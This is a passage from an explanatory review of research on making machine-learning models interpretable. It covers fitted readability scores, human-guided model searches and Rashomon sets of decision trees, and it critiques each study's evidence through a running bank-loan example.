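Running the search once per limit is practical when the limit is a whole number of features, but less practical for a fitted score that can take hundreds of values. An alternative is to treat the score as a separate objective and look for the whole front in one run.

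### A score learned from a quiz

Virgolin and colleagues did this with the score from their quiz, in which 334 people each answered eight questions about randomly generated formulas. Half of the questions tested simulatability, for example by asking for the approximate value of

(5*x*₁ + 1) / cos(*x*₂ − 3.14)

when *x*₁ = 8 and *x*₂ = 6.28. (It is about −41.) The other half tested decomposability, for example by asking whether the output stays within bounds as one variable moves through a range. Every question had four options, so someone who guessed would be right about a quarter of the time.

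Respondents rated their confidence from 1 to 4, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying it by the share of correct answers. For example, if 80% of the answers about a group of similar formulas were correct and the average confidence was 3 out of 4, the result was 0.8 × 2/3, or 53%. Multiplying by confidence lowers the score of formulas that people get right by guessing, but also of formulas that happened to go to modest respondents. The researchers fitted a linear score to the 73 groups with enough answers:

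score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5*n*_o − 3.4*n*_nao − 4.5*n*_naoc.

Here ℓ is the number of parts (variables, constants and operations), *n*_o is the number of operations, *n*_nao is the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sines, and *n*_naoc is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation is applied directly to another. The score explained 54.5% of the variation among held-out groups (test R² = 0.545).

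Consider *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅, which has five variables and four arithmetic operations. Its score is

79.1 − 0.2 × 9 − 0.5 × 4 = 75.3.

The formula sin(log *x*₁) has only three parts, but both of its operations are non-arithmetic and one is inside the other. If this counts as one composition, the score is

79.1 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 − 3.4 × 2 − 4.5 × 1 = 66.2.

If each function in the chain counts, *n*_naoc is 2 and the score is 61.7. Virgolin and colleagues don't work through a nested example, but the longer formula is easier to interpret under either count. Minimising size would favour the shorter formula instead.

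With these weights, adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while nesting one more function lowers it by 8.6, so a layer of nesting counts about as much as nine or ten extra terms. This may be reasonable for short formulas, but no respondent saw a sum of 20 terms.

### What the score achieved in a search

Virgolin and colleagues used genetic programming, which imitates evolution, to find formulas. One version minimised prediction error and maximised the fitted score, while the other minimised error and formula size. Each search started with 1,000 random formulas. In each of 100 rounds, it favoured formulas that few others beat on both objectives, and preferred those unlike their neighbours on the front. It then created new formulas by swapping pieces between the selected formulas and changing individual parts. The researchers ran each version 50 times on each of 13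 datasets, five artificial and eight real.

They compared formulas at the same relative position on each version's front. Near the most accurate end, formulas from the search with the fitted score had significantly lower errors on new data for nine datasets. A quarter of the way along the front, they had significantly lower errors for seven.

However, formulas at the same position on two fronts aren't necessarily equally readable. The table shows median results for two of the real datasets. Always predicting the average gives an error of 1, and the penalty is the number of points a formula loses from 79.1.

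| Dataset | Second objective | Position on front | Test error | Parts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | Fitted score | 5% | 0.519 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Airfoil | Size | 5% | 0.586 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Airfoil | Fitted score | 50% | 0.586 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Boston housing | Fitted score | 5% | 0.287 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Boston housing | Size | 5% | 0.338 | 4 | 7.4 |
| Boston housing | Fitted score | 50% | 0.332 | 5 | 2.0 |

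On the airfoil data, the fitted score seems to do better at the 5% position, but its formulas there are more than twice as long and have a larger penalty. Among five-part formulas, the two versions have the same error. The Boston results are more favourable to the fitted score. Halfway along its front, the search that used it roughly matched the lowest errors of the search that minimised size, with a much smaller penalty.

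The score may also have helped for reasons unrelated to readability. Because it combines four counts, a formula is less likely to be worse than another on both objectives, so the search keeps more kinds of formula. On the airfoil data, the median front had six formulas with the fitted score and three with size. Virgolin and colleagues think this diversity explains why the search found more accurate formulas. If so, a score with arbitrary weights might have worked equally well, but they did not test one. They also acknowledge that size is a simplistic baseline, and that the improvement in readability may come only from counting non-arithmetic operations.

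### What the score leaves out

The respondents saw variables called *x*₁ and *x*₂, so their answers can't reflect what a variable means. The score is the same for "weight divided by height squared", which a doctor would recognise, as for the meaningless "age divided by postcode squared". It also doesn't depend on whether a variable affects the output in the direction people expect, or whether a constant is 2 or 2.7183.

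The formulas in the search were also less readable than they looked. The researchers had standardised every input, so a value of 1 for income would mean one standard deviation above the average, not $1. To convert a formula's output into a prediction, a user would also have to multiply it by one constant and add another. The score includes neither step. Every formula needs the same steps, so leaving them out doesn't change which one ranks highest, but the steps affect whether anyone could use that formula by hand.

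### Ratings of features

One remedy is to ask people about the features themselves. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, collected about 30 ratings for each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and the other about identifying smokers from medical measurements. Participants rated whether they knew what a feature measured, understood its units and could tell a high value from a low one. They also rated whether it was fair and important for the outcome, so a feature they understood perfectly could still lose points if they considered it unfair or unimportant.

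The researchers used the ratings to choose among useful features. They ranked the features by how much they helped a random forest, kept the top nine for the phone company data and the top eight for the smoking data, and then chose the five that people understood best. For comparison, they trained another random forest on the five most useful features, ignoring the ratings. In the smoking data, using the ratings meant replacing two blood measurements, Gtp and serum creatinine, with age and weight.

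Replacing obscure features with familiar ones had almost no effect on accuracy. For the phone company, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each outcome, was 75.3% with the ratings and 75.4% without them. For smoking, it was 75.5% with them and 75.4% without. However, limiting both models to five features did lower accuracy. A random forest with all 24 medical features averaged 83.1%, even though the researchers had not tuned its settings.

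Participants then judged one-sentence explanations of the predictions, based on Shapley values. For example, a customer would leave because they had a month-to-month contract and above-average charges. In one test, 59 people rated explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. Explanations with the more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the phone company and 0.08 points higher for smoking, but neither difference was statistically significant.

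In the other test, 60 people compared explanations of the same prediction and picked the one they understood better. They chose the one with the more understandable features in 185 of 300 cases for the phone company and 200 of 300 for smoking. After adjusting for differences between participants, the estimated probabilities of that choice were 64.5% and about 71.5%, both significantly above chance.

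These results are compatible, because people differed greatly in how generously they rated explanations, a problem that direct comparisons avoid. The comparisons are good evidence that people preferred the familiar features, but weaker evidence of understanding, because nobody had to answer a question about the model. The explanations also describe a random forest that no participant could have read.

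### Groups of features

Users can also shape the structure of a model directly, without a score. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024), in *InterpretCC*, present neural networks that use only some of their inputs for each case. In one version, people sort the features into groups. A bank's officers might choose "payment history", "income and savings" and "the loan itself". Each group *i* has its own small network *fᵢ*, and the prediction is

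Σ *Gᵢ*(*x*) × *fᵢ*(features in group *i*),

where *Gᵢ*(*x*) is the weight that a further network, the gate, gives to group *i* for applicant *x*. During training every group can contribute, but afterwards the model ignores groups with low weights. An officer could then learn that a refusal was based 70% on payment history and 30% on the loan itself.

This works like a limit, because the groups are fixed before training and the model can't mix features from different groups within one small network. A poor grouping can reduce accuracy. Swamy and colleagues used 45 activity features to predict whether students would pass online courses. On one course, balanced accuracy was 81.6% with features grouped by type of learning behaviour, but 69.6% with features grouped by the research paper that had proposed them. An ordinary network achieved 73.0%. Averaged over four courses, the three groupings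 differed by less than three percentage points.

Swamy and colleagues overstate what users can tell when they say a prediction was made "because and only because" of the active groups. The gate takes every feature as input, including those in the groups it switches off, so a change in an applicant's income could alter which groups are active even if the group containing income is switched off. Officers also can't see how the network for payment history turns missed payments into an estimate of risk.

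The researchers showed 56 teachers explanations of predictions about four students. The teachers rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria and ranked the criteria by importance. The researchers turned these rankings into weights for an overall score. Usefulness had the largest weight (0.28) and conciseness the smallest (0.12), although conciseness is the criterion closest to the size measures that designers usually minimise.

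The version with groups scored 3.41 overall, compared with 3.38 and 3.20 for the two rival interpretable networks. A simpler version of InterpretCC, which selects individual features without groups, scored highest at 3.78. The presentation may have affected these results, because the researchers had to heavily rework the rival networks' explanations to make them readable for teachers. The groups came from research on learning, not from the teachers, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a model built around groups they chose themselves.

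## What happens when people guide the search as it runs?

In the methods so far, people answer questions first, and a search then optimises the score fitted to their answers. By the end, the search may be producing models unlike any that people judged. An alternative is to ask people about models as the search produces them, and use each answer to guide it. The bank's officers would then spend their time judging trees that already predict defaults well, and the bank would find out early if the score was favouring trees the officers disliked. Researchers tried versions of this in five studies between 2018 and 2025, with mixed results.

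### Timing people as they read

In their 2018 study, Lage and colleagues set a minimum accuracy and then optimised reading speed. They trained 500 decision trees for each dataset, varying the depth and other settings so that the trees would differ, and kept only those above the accuracy threshold. Trees that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous had to be right 95% of the time, though the best reached 100%. Trees that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 had to reach 80%, and the best reached 83%. This step is quick and needs no people, but timing readers is slow, so they had to choose carefully which trees to test.

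It chooses with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts how long people will take on an untested tree from their times on similar trees, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of

predicted time − κ × uncertainty,

where κ was 1 in the experiments. Suppose the prediction for one of the bank's trees is 20 seconds, give or take 2, and for another it is 24 seconds, give or take 10. The values are 18 and 14, so the officers get the 24-second tree next, because it might turn out to be much faster than expected. If it turns out to be slow, the predictions for similar trees rise too.

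Trees count as similar if they rely on the same features to the same extent. This measure ignores tree size, so a 7-node tree and a 15-node tree could get almost the same prediction even if officers read one of them much faster.

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues ran simulations that used a count in place of human judgment. For each pair of standard counts, such as mean path length and number of features, they took the best model by one and looked up its rank by the other. A rank of 0 would mean that the same model was best by both, but some of the best models by one count ranked far down the list by the other. A bank that minimised path length for officers who cared about the number of features could therefore miss the tree they wanted. Ranks may exaggerate the problem, though, since two trees that differ by a single node can be many places apart.

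Another simulation supports asking people even if their answers are imprecise. Lage and colleagues compared searching with the wrong count, computed on many cases, and with the right count, computed on only a few. Searching with the right count could find better models despite the small sample, although neural networks needed more cases than trees did. They concluded that a noisy measurement of what users care about may be better than an exact measurement of something else. The simulation only partly supports this, because its noise came entirely from using few cases, while real readers also differ from one another and get tired or distracted.

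The human experiment used graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, nine for the mushroom data and seven for the census data. Everyone in a group took an eight-question quiz on what one tree predicts for given cases. The group's average response time determined which tree they saw next, and this continued for ten trees. Two more quizzes covered trees that did best on the standard counts.

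Response times fell over the ten trees on both datasets and ended up close to those for the trees that did best on the counts. The search settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features for the census data. People's response times alone guided the algorithm, which had no access to these counts. A designer could have found equally fast trees by using the counts, but would have had to know which count to use for each dataset.

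Lage and colleagues infer that different kinds of simplicity matter for different datasets. The evidence is weak because they did only one run per dataset and the differences in response time were not statistically significant. Participants also got more practice as the search went on, which could have made the later trees seem easier. To check this, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became about two seconds faster, a small change compared with the differences between trees. Practice therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though other people may learn faster.

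Lage and colleagues had hoped to use workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Calling the same workers back each time the algorithm chose a new tree would have been hard, so different workers saw different trees. In a pilot, 33 workers averaged 31.6 seconds on a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 workers averaged 30.9 seconds on a tree with long paths. The standard errors were about 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so the results were too imprecise to tell which tree was easier. With that much variation, detecting a three-second difference at two standard errors would require nearly 200 workers per tree. At $2 per worker, testing ten trees would cost almost $4,000. Even with groups as small as the pilot's, they estimated that a full run would cost about $1,000.

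Using the same people throughout removes much of this noise, because a slow reader is slow on every tree. The bank can do this easily, since its officers come to work every day and will use the tree themselves.

### A search for each person

The group average in that experiment produces one model for everyone. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) instead ran a separate search for each person. Their system, ML-PIE, uses genetic programming to evolve 256 formulas over 50 rounds. It has two objectives, accuracy and a neural network's estimate of how interpretable the user finds each formula. During the search, the user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the one they find more interpretable.

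The network describes each formula by six numbers. Four, including the formula's size, are much like the counts in the survey formula, the score fitted to quiz answers in 2020. The others are its number of constants and its number of different variables. After each click, the program adjusts the network to reduce

loss = score of the rejected formula − score of the chosen formula.

If the network gave the rejected formula 0.5 and the chosen one 0.2, the loss is 0.3, and the adjustment moves the two scores towards the right order. The scores have no meaning by themselves, but the search uses them only to rank formulas.

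ML-PIE chooses which formulas to show the user by scoring each one ten times, with about a quarter of the network's units switched off at random each time, and picking those whose scores vary the most. Before the user's first click, the network trains on 100 random formulas labelled using the survey formula.

Asking users questions during the search keeps the questions relevant, because every formula on the screen comes from the current population. But the objective then changes while the search is optimising it, and a slow user may influence only the last few rounds. A run took about ten minutes, and the search never paused for an answer.

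The participants were 61 engineering students in Italy and Sweden. They completed 49 runs on Boston house prices and 45 on German credit decisions. The researchers then had all the trained networks rank the roughly 9,000 formulas that the searches had found, and compared the rankings using the Spearman footrule:

footrule = (3/*r*²) × Σ |position in one ranking − position in the other|,

where *r* is the number of formulas. (If *r* is odd, *r*² − 1 replaces *r*².) Identical rankings give 0, unrelated ones give about 1, and opposite ones give 1.5. The average between two students was about 0.13, which means that a formula's position differed by around 390 places out of 9,000. For unrelated rankings, the difference would be about 3,000 places. The students' rankings were further from the survey formula's (0.2) and from a ranking by size (0.25) than from one another's.

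On average, then, the students appear to have had similar tastes, although some pairs disagreed strongly. But the footrule compares the students' networks, and taste isn't the only thing that affects those. All the networks started from the same survey formula, which would make them more similar. They also had random starting weights and limited feedback, which would make them differ even if two students had identical tastes. To separate taste from noise, the researchers would need to know how much two networks differ when the same student trains both on the same data, and the study doesn't include that comparison.

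At the end of each run, the students compared formulas from their own search with formulas from searches that used the survey formula or size. The formulas in each pair had similar accuracy, and the students didn't know which search had produced each one. The table shows the approximate lead of the students' own formulas, in percentage points, for relatively complex formulas (30% of the way along the front from its most accurate end).

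| Dataset | Against the survey formula | Against size |
|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 15 | 20 |
| German credit | 10 | −7 |

Halfway along the front, where formulas are simpler, the choice of objective made little difference. Plain size won on the German credit data, probably because the accurate formulas there were mostly sums and differences of variables. When formulas differ in little except length, there is little for a personal score to learn. The same would likely be true for the bank if all its candidate trees use familiar features and ordinary yes-or-no questions.

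The leads are also small for the number of students. If each of the 49 Boston runs contributed one answer, a 20-point lead would be about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Personalisation also made the models slightly less accurate. Halfway along the Boston front, the average test error was 28.9 with the students' own formulas, 25.0 with the survey formula and 24.2 with size. Virgolin and colleagues attribute this to the noisy objective and suggest giving the search more computing time.

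They also point out that the students were not experts in house prices or credit risk and, as in the 2020 quiz, never learned what the variables meant.

### When people preferred models made without them

Three of the researchers returned to ML-PIE in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues, 2024), with a less encouraging result. The team wanted a version that would also work for decision trees and other models. The six numbers from 2021 suit only formulas, so the team replaced them with general descriptions of a model's parts.

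The simplest description counts how often each operator and each variable appears, counts the constants, and adds three numbers about the model's shape. With seven operators, a dataset with *d* variables needs

7 + *d* + 1 + 3

inputs, which comes to 24 for the Boston data. The most detailed description also records where each part appears. For a dataset with six variables, it uses 210 inputs, compared with 17 for simple counts.

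Nadizar and colleagues first tested the descriptions on simulated users, who followed rules such as "smaller is better" or weighted every operator differently in every position. With up to 150 answers, simple counts generally worked best. The detailed description could capture more complicated preferences, but it needed many more answers. Training the network in advance on 20 labelled pairs helped at first, but a network without this training performed as well after 20 to 25 answers.

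These tests also raised doubts about picking the most uncertain formulas. In the 2021 study's simulation, this made the network learn faster. In the new tests, random questions usually worked at least as well, and picking by uncertainty worked better only after 200 to 400 answers. A network trained on only a few of a user's answers may be poor at selecting useful questions. The researchers therefore used random questions and simple counts in the experiment with people.

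They also tested simulated users who answered every five seconds, slowly at first and quickly later, or quickly at first and slowly later. None of these patterns noticeably affected the quality of the resulting Pareto fronts, and neither did using a fully trained network from the start. A changing objective therefore doesn't seem to be a serious problem in itself. But a user who answers every five seconds for ten minutes gives about 120 answers, and real people gave far fewer.

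The 42 participants were computer science and engineering students at the University of Trieste. Each ran searches of about ten minutes on Boston house prices and on the heating needs of buildings. They then compared four pairs of formulas per dataset without knowing their origin, and could say that both were equally readable or unreadable. On average, they preferred the formulas from searches that had used size or the survey formula to those from searches they had guided themselves.

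Nadizar and colleagues offer two main explanations. Participants gave barely 50 answers per run, compared with about 100 in 2021, perhaps because they received no reward and had no interest in the subject. The network also had more to learn from each answer, because its description of a formula was larger. (Nadizar and colleagues say the 2021 network had four inputs, but it had six.) In their simulations, the network typically couldn't rank formulas well with fewer than 50 answers. It also often mispredicted the real students' choices, whereas such mistakes were rare in 2021.

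More inputs would require more answers. A student who dislikes long formulas could teach this to the 2021 network through a single number, the formula's size. The 2024 network had to learn separately that each of 13 variables makes a formula longer. Counting variables separately is useful if people care which variables appear, as loan officers would, but it added work for little benefit when students saw only numbered symbols.

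The explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. The 2024 system chose its questions at random, used a network with one fewer layer, and trained it differently. One of the datasets was new, and participants could declare a tie. Nadizar and colleagues also report that people who gave many answers tended to prefer their own formulas. This fits the explanation, but those people may have been more careful or consistent, which would help the network however many answers they gave.

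A direct test would randomly assign people to give either 50 or 100 answers and to use either six or 24 inputs, while keeping everything else the same. The search would have to wait for answers so that slow participants also reached their quota. If 50 answers were too few, people who gave 100 should prefer their own formulas with either number of inputs. If 24 inputs were too many, using six should help even people who gave only 50 answers. To detect a 20-point lead at two standard errors, each of the four groups would need about 100 judgments from different people.

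The researchers could start with a check that needs no new participants. They could retrain both kinds of network on the answers from 2021, using the first 50 and then all of them, and compare how well each predicts answers left out of training. This would show how quickly the networks learn, but not which formulas the students would have ended up with.

A fuller experiment would also show some people formulas from a search that someone else had guided. If they liked these as much as formulas from their own search, the benefit would come from human guidance in general rather than from personalisation, and the bank could combine its officers' answers. Neither study included this comparison.

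### Rating explanations while a classifier trains

People can also guide the training of a model that they cannot read. In *Interactive Personalization of Classifiers for Explainability using Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta (2023) studied this with a neural network that recognises ten breeds of cat and dog. A post-hoc explanation based on Shapley values coloured the parts of each picture that contributed to the network's answer.

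The system adjusted three settings: the size of each change to the network's weights during training, how often training switches off random units, and how much to blur a picture before dividing it into the segments that the explanation colours. In each round, the system trained a new classifier, which took about ten minutes, and showed the participant explanations for the same 12 pictures. It then used the classifier's accuracy and the participant's ratings to choose new settings. The selection method resembles that of Lage and colleagues, but it models both accuracy and ratings and looks for settings that would extend the Pareto front.

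Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 10 on how much of the animal's body it coloured, how much of the animal's main features it coloured, and how well it avoided the background. The objective was to maximise the average of the three ratings. Each of the 12 participants completed 20 rounds with pictures of chihuahuas and 20 with pictures of three dog breeds, for a total of 1,440 ratings across all participants. The rounds took each person about six and a half hours. Participants switched between two computers so that they could rate on one while the other was training. The whole study took about seven hours per person and paid €90.

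Most participants gained around 2 points on the 10-point scale in exchange for up to 2% of accuracy. The best classifiers were about 97% accurate, so a 2% loss means roughly five mistakes per 100 pictures instead of three. That might be acceptable for sorting pet photos, but a bank would notice a two-thirds increase in bad loan decisions.

The improvement carried over to new pictures. In a blind test on 40 such pictures, participants rated explanations from their own settings above those from a baseline, for which the researchers had tuned the classifier for accuracy and tuned the segments separately. This held even for breeds that participants had not seen during tuning. When they ranked the explanations by how sensible they seemed, participants again preferred the personalised ones.

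A further test kept the most accurate classifier and personalised only the blur setting. The personalised setting was rated higher than a standard value for the breeds used in tuning, but the ratings hardly differed for other breeds, and the rankings showed no significant preference. Chandramouli and colleagues suggest that the standard value was already good. Someone who wants to keep all the accuracy may therefore gain little from hours of rating, at least where a sensible default exists.

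The rating scale is a more serious weakness. It rewards an explanation for colouring the animal, which need not be what the classifier used. Suppose a classifier recognises chihuahuas by the sofas they tend to sit on. An explanation that correctly coloured the sofa would score worse than one that wrongly coloured the dog. The rounds of tuning also changed the classifier, so some of the gain may have come from networks that paid more attention to the animal. The ratings can't separate this welcome change from explanations that became more plausible without becoming more faithful to what the classifier used. The bank would have the same problem if it asked officers to rate explanations by how prominently they mention payment history.

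The scale also left little room for personal taste. Participants could decide which of an animal's features were the main ones, but 11 of the 12 chose the head and the other chose the face. Chandramouli and colleagues did not expect this agreement and recommend that future studies use a task on which people differ. Since the participants were looking for almost the same thing, one set of tuned settings might have suited them all, but the study did not test whether people preferred their own settings to another participant's.

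### A larger test with readable models

Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, avoided both the loss of accuracy and unfaithful explanations. They trained 92 generalized additive models (GAMs) in advance to predict demand for rental bikes. All had similar accuracy, explaining at least 83% of the variation in demand, but they differed in which features they left out, how many interactions they included, how detailed their curves were, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. People influenced which of these models to look at next, so they could not end up with one that explained less than 83% of the variation.

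The 108 participants had at least two years of management experience and played the manager of a bike-rental company. They rated different models from 1 to 7 on how helpful each was for drawing business conclusions. The system turned each rating into a plus or a minus and learned a weight for every setting. To choose the next model, it randomly drew a set of weights that was plausible given the ratings so far, then showed the model that scored highest with those weights. Early on, when many sets of weights were plausible, this produced a varied selection. Later it concentrated on models like those the person had rated well. At the end, 53 people received the model the process had chosen for them, and the other 55 received one at random.

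The 53 people ended up with 44 different models, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as evidence that needs differ from person to person. But assigning each person one of the 92 models at random would have produced about 40 different models on average, so we can't tell from the count whether the system found real differences in taste or just responded to noise.

Rosenberger and colleagues also argue that people's ratings were consistent, because the same person often gave all pluses or all minuses to models with the same setting. But someone who finds every model helpful would give all pluses whatever the setting. And if a person rates only two models with a given setting, the ratings will match half the time by chance.

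Participants then wrote five conclusions from their assigned model, and the researchers scored each one out of 6 for how specific it was, how well it used the business context and how many variables it combined. The average score was 1.82 with personalised models and 1.88 with random ones, not a significant difference. Perceived usefulness was almost identical in the two groups (5.98 and 5.97 out of 7), as were ease of use and effort. Ratings of the final model's helpfulness came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.053).

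Perhaps the task was too easy for personalisation to help. The models had at most five features, everyone had completed a tutorial, and both groups found their models very usable. The scores may also have missed differences in understanding, because most of the conclusions only described the curves. Still, this was the largest of the experiments and had a proper control group. It gives the bank no reason to expect that choosing a tree for each officer would improve decisions.

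### How many answers, and how many hours

The studies took very different amounts of people's time. The estimate for the timed quizzes assumes the researchers spent as long on each question as the crowd workers did in the pilot.

| Task | People | Work per person | Time per person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed quizzes on trees, 2018 | 9 and 7 | 96 questions | About 50 minutes | One tree per group, about as fast to read as the best by standard counts |
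| Comparing formulas, 2021 | 61 | About 100 comparisons per search | 10 minutes per search | Own formulas modestly ahead in three of four comparisons |
| Comparing formulas, 2024 | 42 | About 50 comparisons per search | 10 minutes per search | Formulas made without the user preferred |
| Rating explanations of pictures, 2023 | 12 | 1,440 ratings during tuning | About 7 hours | Higher ratings for up to 2% less accuracy |
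| Rating GAMs, 2025 | 108 | Ratings, then five written conclusions | At most 60 minutes | No significant benefit |

Comparing formulas takes by far the least time, but ten minutes may not be enough. The number of answers needed depends on how much of the score has to be learned from them. In the Sudoku study by Foschini and colleagues, a weighted sum of 12 counts did worse than simply minimising size after 10 comparisons, but much better after 30. The neural networks for formulas seem to have needed between 50 and 100 comparisons, and detailed descriptions of a model would need hundreds. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from different tasks. With a few dozen answers per officer, a small weighted sum is the safer choice.

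The bank could also make each answer more informative by asking the officers for a few ratings as well as comparisons. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares ways of collecting feedback while an optimiser runs, and an interface that combined ratings with rankings did best.

People take longer to answer questions when the models are harder to compare. *EvoMaestro* (2026) reports interviews about searches in which a language model writes and revises computer programs. Participants felt overwhelmed by the information on the screen, but couldn't tell what strategy each program was using or which programs were promising. They found short descriptions of the changes most helpful, though these were easy to miss. One participant routinely pasted code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea behind it was. The bank's officers might also need to see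 the differences highlighted if they had to compare large trees, although the highlighting would influence what they noticed.

Some recent work lets people do more than choose between two options. In *Interactive Symbolic Regression through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), domain experts and a learning system take turns developing a formula. Other researchers save human time by leaving people out of the process. For example, *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses language models to answer the interpretability tests, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such stand-ins can answer without using the explanations they are supposed to read.

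A single shared tree also suits the bank better than a personal tree for each officer. Two trees can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular applicant, so with personal trees, whether someone got a loan could depend on which officer handled the application. The officers could instead take quizzes as a group, as in the 2018 study. At the crowd workers' pace, a group of nine would need about six hours of combined work to test ten trees, plus about an hour for comparison with the trees that score best on the standard counts.

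## Can users choose among equally accurate models?

The bank could compute every tree that is nearly as good as the best one and let its officers pick, rather than writing their preferences into an objective. The officers could then choose for reasons that nobody had thought to put into a formula.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue for this approach. In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first readable model, because they can see its flaws. After each complaint, the modeller normally has to set up and solve a new optimisation problem, a delay the researchers call the interaction bottleneck. For example, if an officer objects to a credit agency's index, the modeller has to forbid the index and train again. If all the good trees have already been computed, the modeller only has to filter out those that use the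 index.

### Which models count as equally good

The statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many equally good models after *Rashomon*, a film that shows four views of the same murder. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models *F* as

*R*(*F*, θ) = {*f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ},

where *L*(*f*) is the share of training cases that model *f* gets wrong, *f*\* is the best model in the class, and θ is the margin. If the best tree is wrong about 14 of the bank's 100 past loans and θ is 0.02, the set contains every tree that makes at most 16 mistakes.

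Programs that compute these sets for trees usually apply a percentage margin to the number of mistakes plus a penalty for each leaf. A tree *t* qualifies if

Obj(*t*) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(best tree).

The table applies this to three trees from the earlier example of a Pareto front, with a penalty of one mistake per leaf.

| Tree | Mistakes | Leaves | Total | Within 5% (at most 23.1) | Within 10% (at most 24.2) |
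|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nodes | 22 | 2 | 24 | No | Yes |
| 7 nodes | 20 | 4 | 24 | No | Yes |
| 15 nodes | 14 | 8 | 22 | Yes | Yes |

All three trees fall within a 10% margin, even though the smallest makes eight more mistakes than the largest. A small tree can qualify partly because of its size, so a bank that wants equally accurate trees should also check the number of mistakes.

Rashomon sets are often large because many outcomes depend partly on chance. A borrower may default after losing their job, which no feature in the application could have predicted. Suppose two trees would be wrong about 10% and 12% of cases if chance played no part, and chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes. A tree with error rate *e* now has an error rate of

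0.8*e* + 0.2(1 − *e*),

which gives 26% and 27.2%. The gap has shrunk from 2 percentage points to 1.2, so a margin of 1.5 points now includes both trees.

Semenova and colleagues describe another way in which noise has this effect. Noise makes complex models do worse on new data than on the training data, so analysts switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger share of the simpler class is close to optimal, because extra depth adds bad trees much faster than good ones. They found this pattern in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. But the simpler class is much smaller, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more models. The set of near-optimal models can also be tiny. Rudin and colleagues, who argue that large sets make it easier to find a simple model without losing accuracy, give the example of data in which a complicated rule determines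 every outcome.

### Computing the set

Checking every tree is impractical. With only ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions on each path, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees, according to *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). The paper's program, TreeFARMS, was the first to list a complete Rashomon set for such trees. It builds trees piece by piece and discards a partial tree once the penalty from its finished leaves is too high, since nothing added later could lower that penalty. The set can still be too large to store. For data on whether criminal defendants reoffend, a 15% margin gave 10¹² trees, so users would have to work with a random sample.

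Users also rarely know in advance what margin will give them a manageable number of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents SORTD, a program that lists trees from best to worst, so the bank could ask for only the best 1,000.

PRAXIS, which Heile and colleagues published in June 2026, is much faster because it accepts a small risk of missing trees. It starts with a budget, the highest total that a tree may have, and then follows these steps:

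1. Take a possible first question and divide the cases by their answers.
2. Use a quick method to find one good subtree for each side, and add up their costs.
3. Drop the question if the sum is over budget. Otherwise, search each side in the same way, with whatever budget the other side leaves.
4. If the search finds a cheaper subtree than the quick method did, add the saving to the other side's budget and search that side again if necessary.

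Suppose the bank's budget is 24. For the question about missed payments, the quick method finds subtrees that cost 9 and 13. Their sum, 22, is within the budget, so the search keeps the question and gives the left side a budget of 24 − 13 = 11. If it then finds a left subtree that costs 8, the right side gets a budget of 24 − 8 = 16.

For the question about loan size, the quick method finds subtrees with scores of 14 and 12. PRAXIS drops the question because their sum, 26, is over the limit. But if the best possible subtrees have scores of 12 and 11, some trees that start with loan size total 23 and belong in the set. PRAXIS can miss trees this way, but it never returns one that is over the limit.

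Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS's results with the complete sets of trees for 22 datasets. On average, PRAXIS found at least 98.4% of the trees for each dataset, and usually all of them. The table compares its time and peak memory with SORTD's for trees up to five questions deep, with a 3% margin.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | SORTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heloc | 2,502 | 65 | 0.4 seconds, 0.1 GB | 52 seconds, 0.3 GB |
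| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds, 0.2 GB | 18 hours, 14 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds, 0.3 GB | 34 hours, 22 GB |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes, 22 GB | Did not finish within 90 hours or 200 GB |

A bank with data like Heloc could use either program, but PRAXIS makes larger problems practical. However, the trees it misses may not be a random sample. Quick methods tend to undervalue questions that help only in combination with others, so PRAXIS is probably more likely to miss trees built on such questions. This would matter if the officers wanted a rare kind of tree.

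All three programs also need yes-or-no features, so someone has to choose the cut-offs before the search starts. If the data includes "income below $38,750" but not "income below $40,000", no tree in the set will use $40,000.

### Browsing the set

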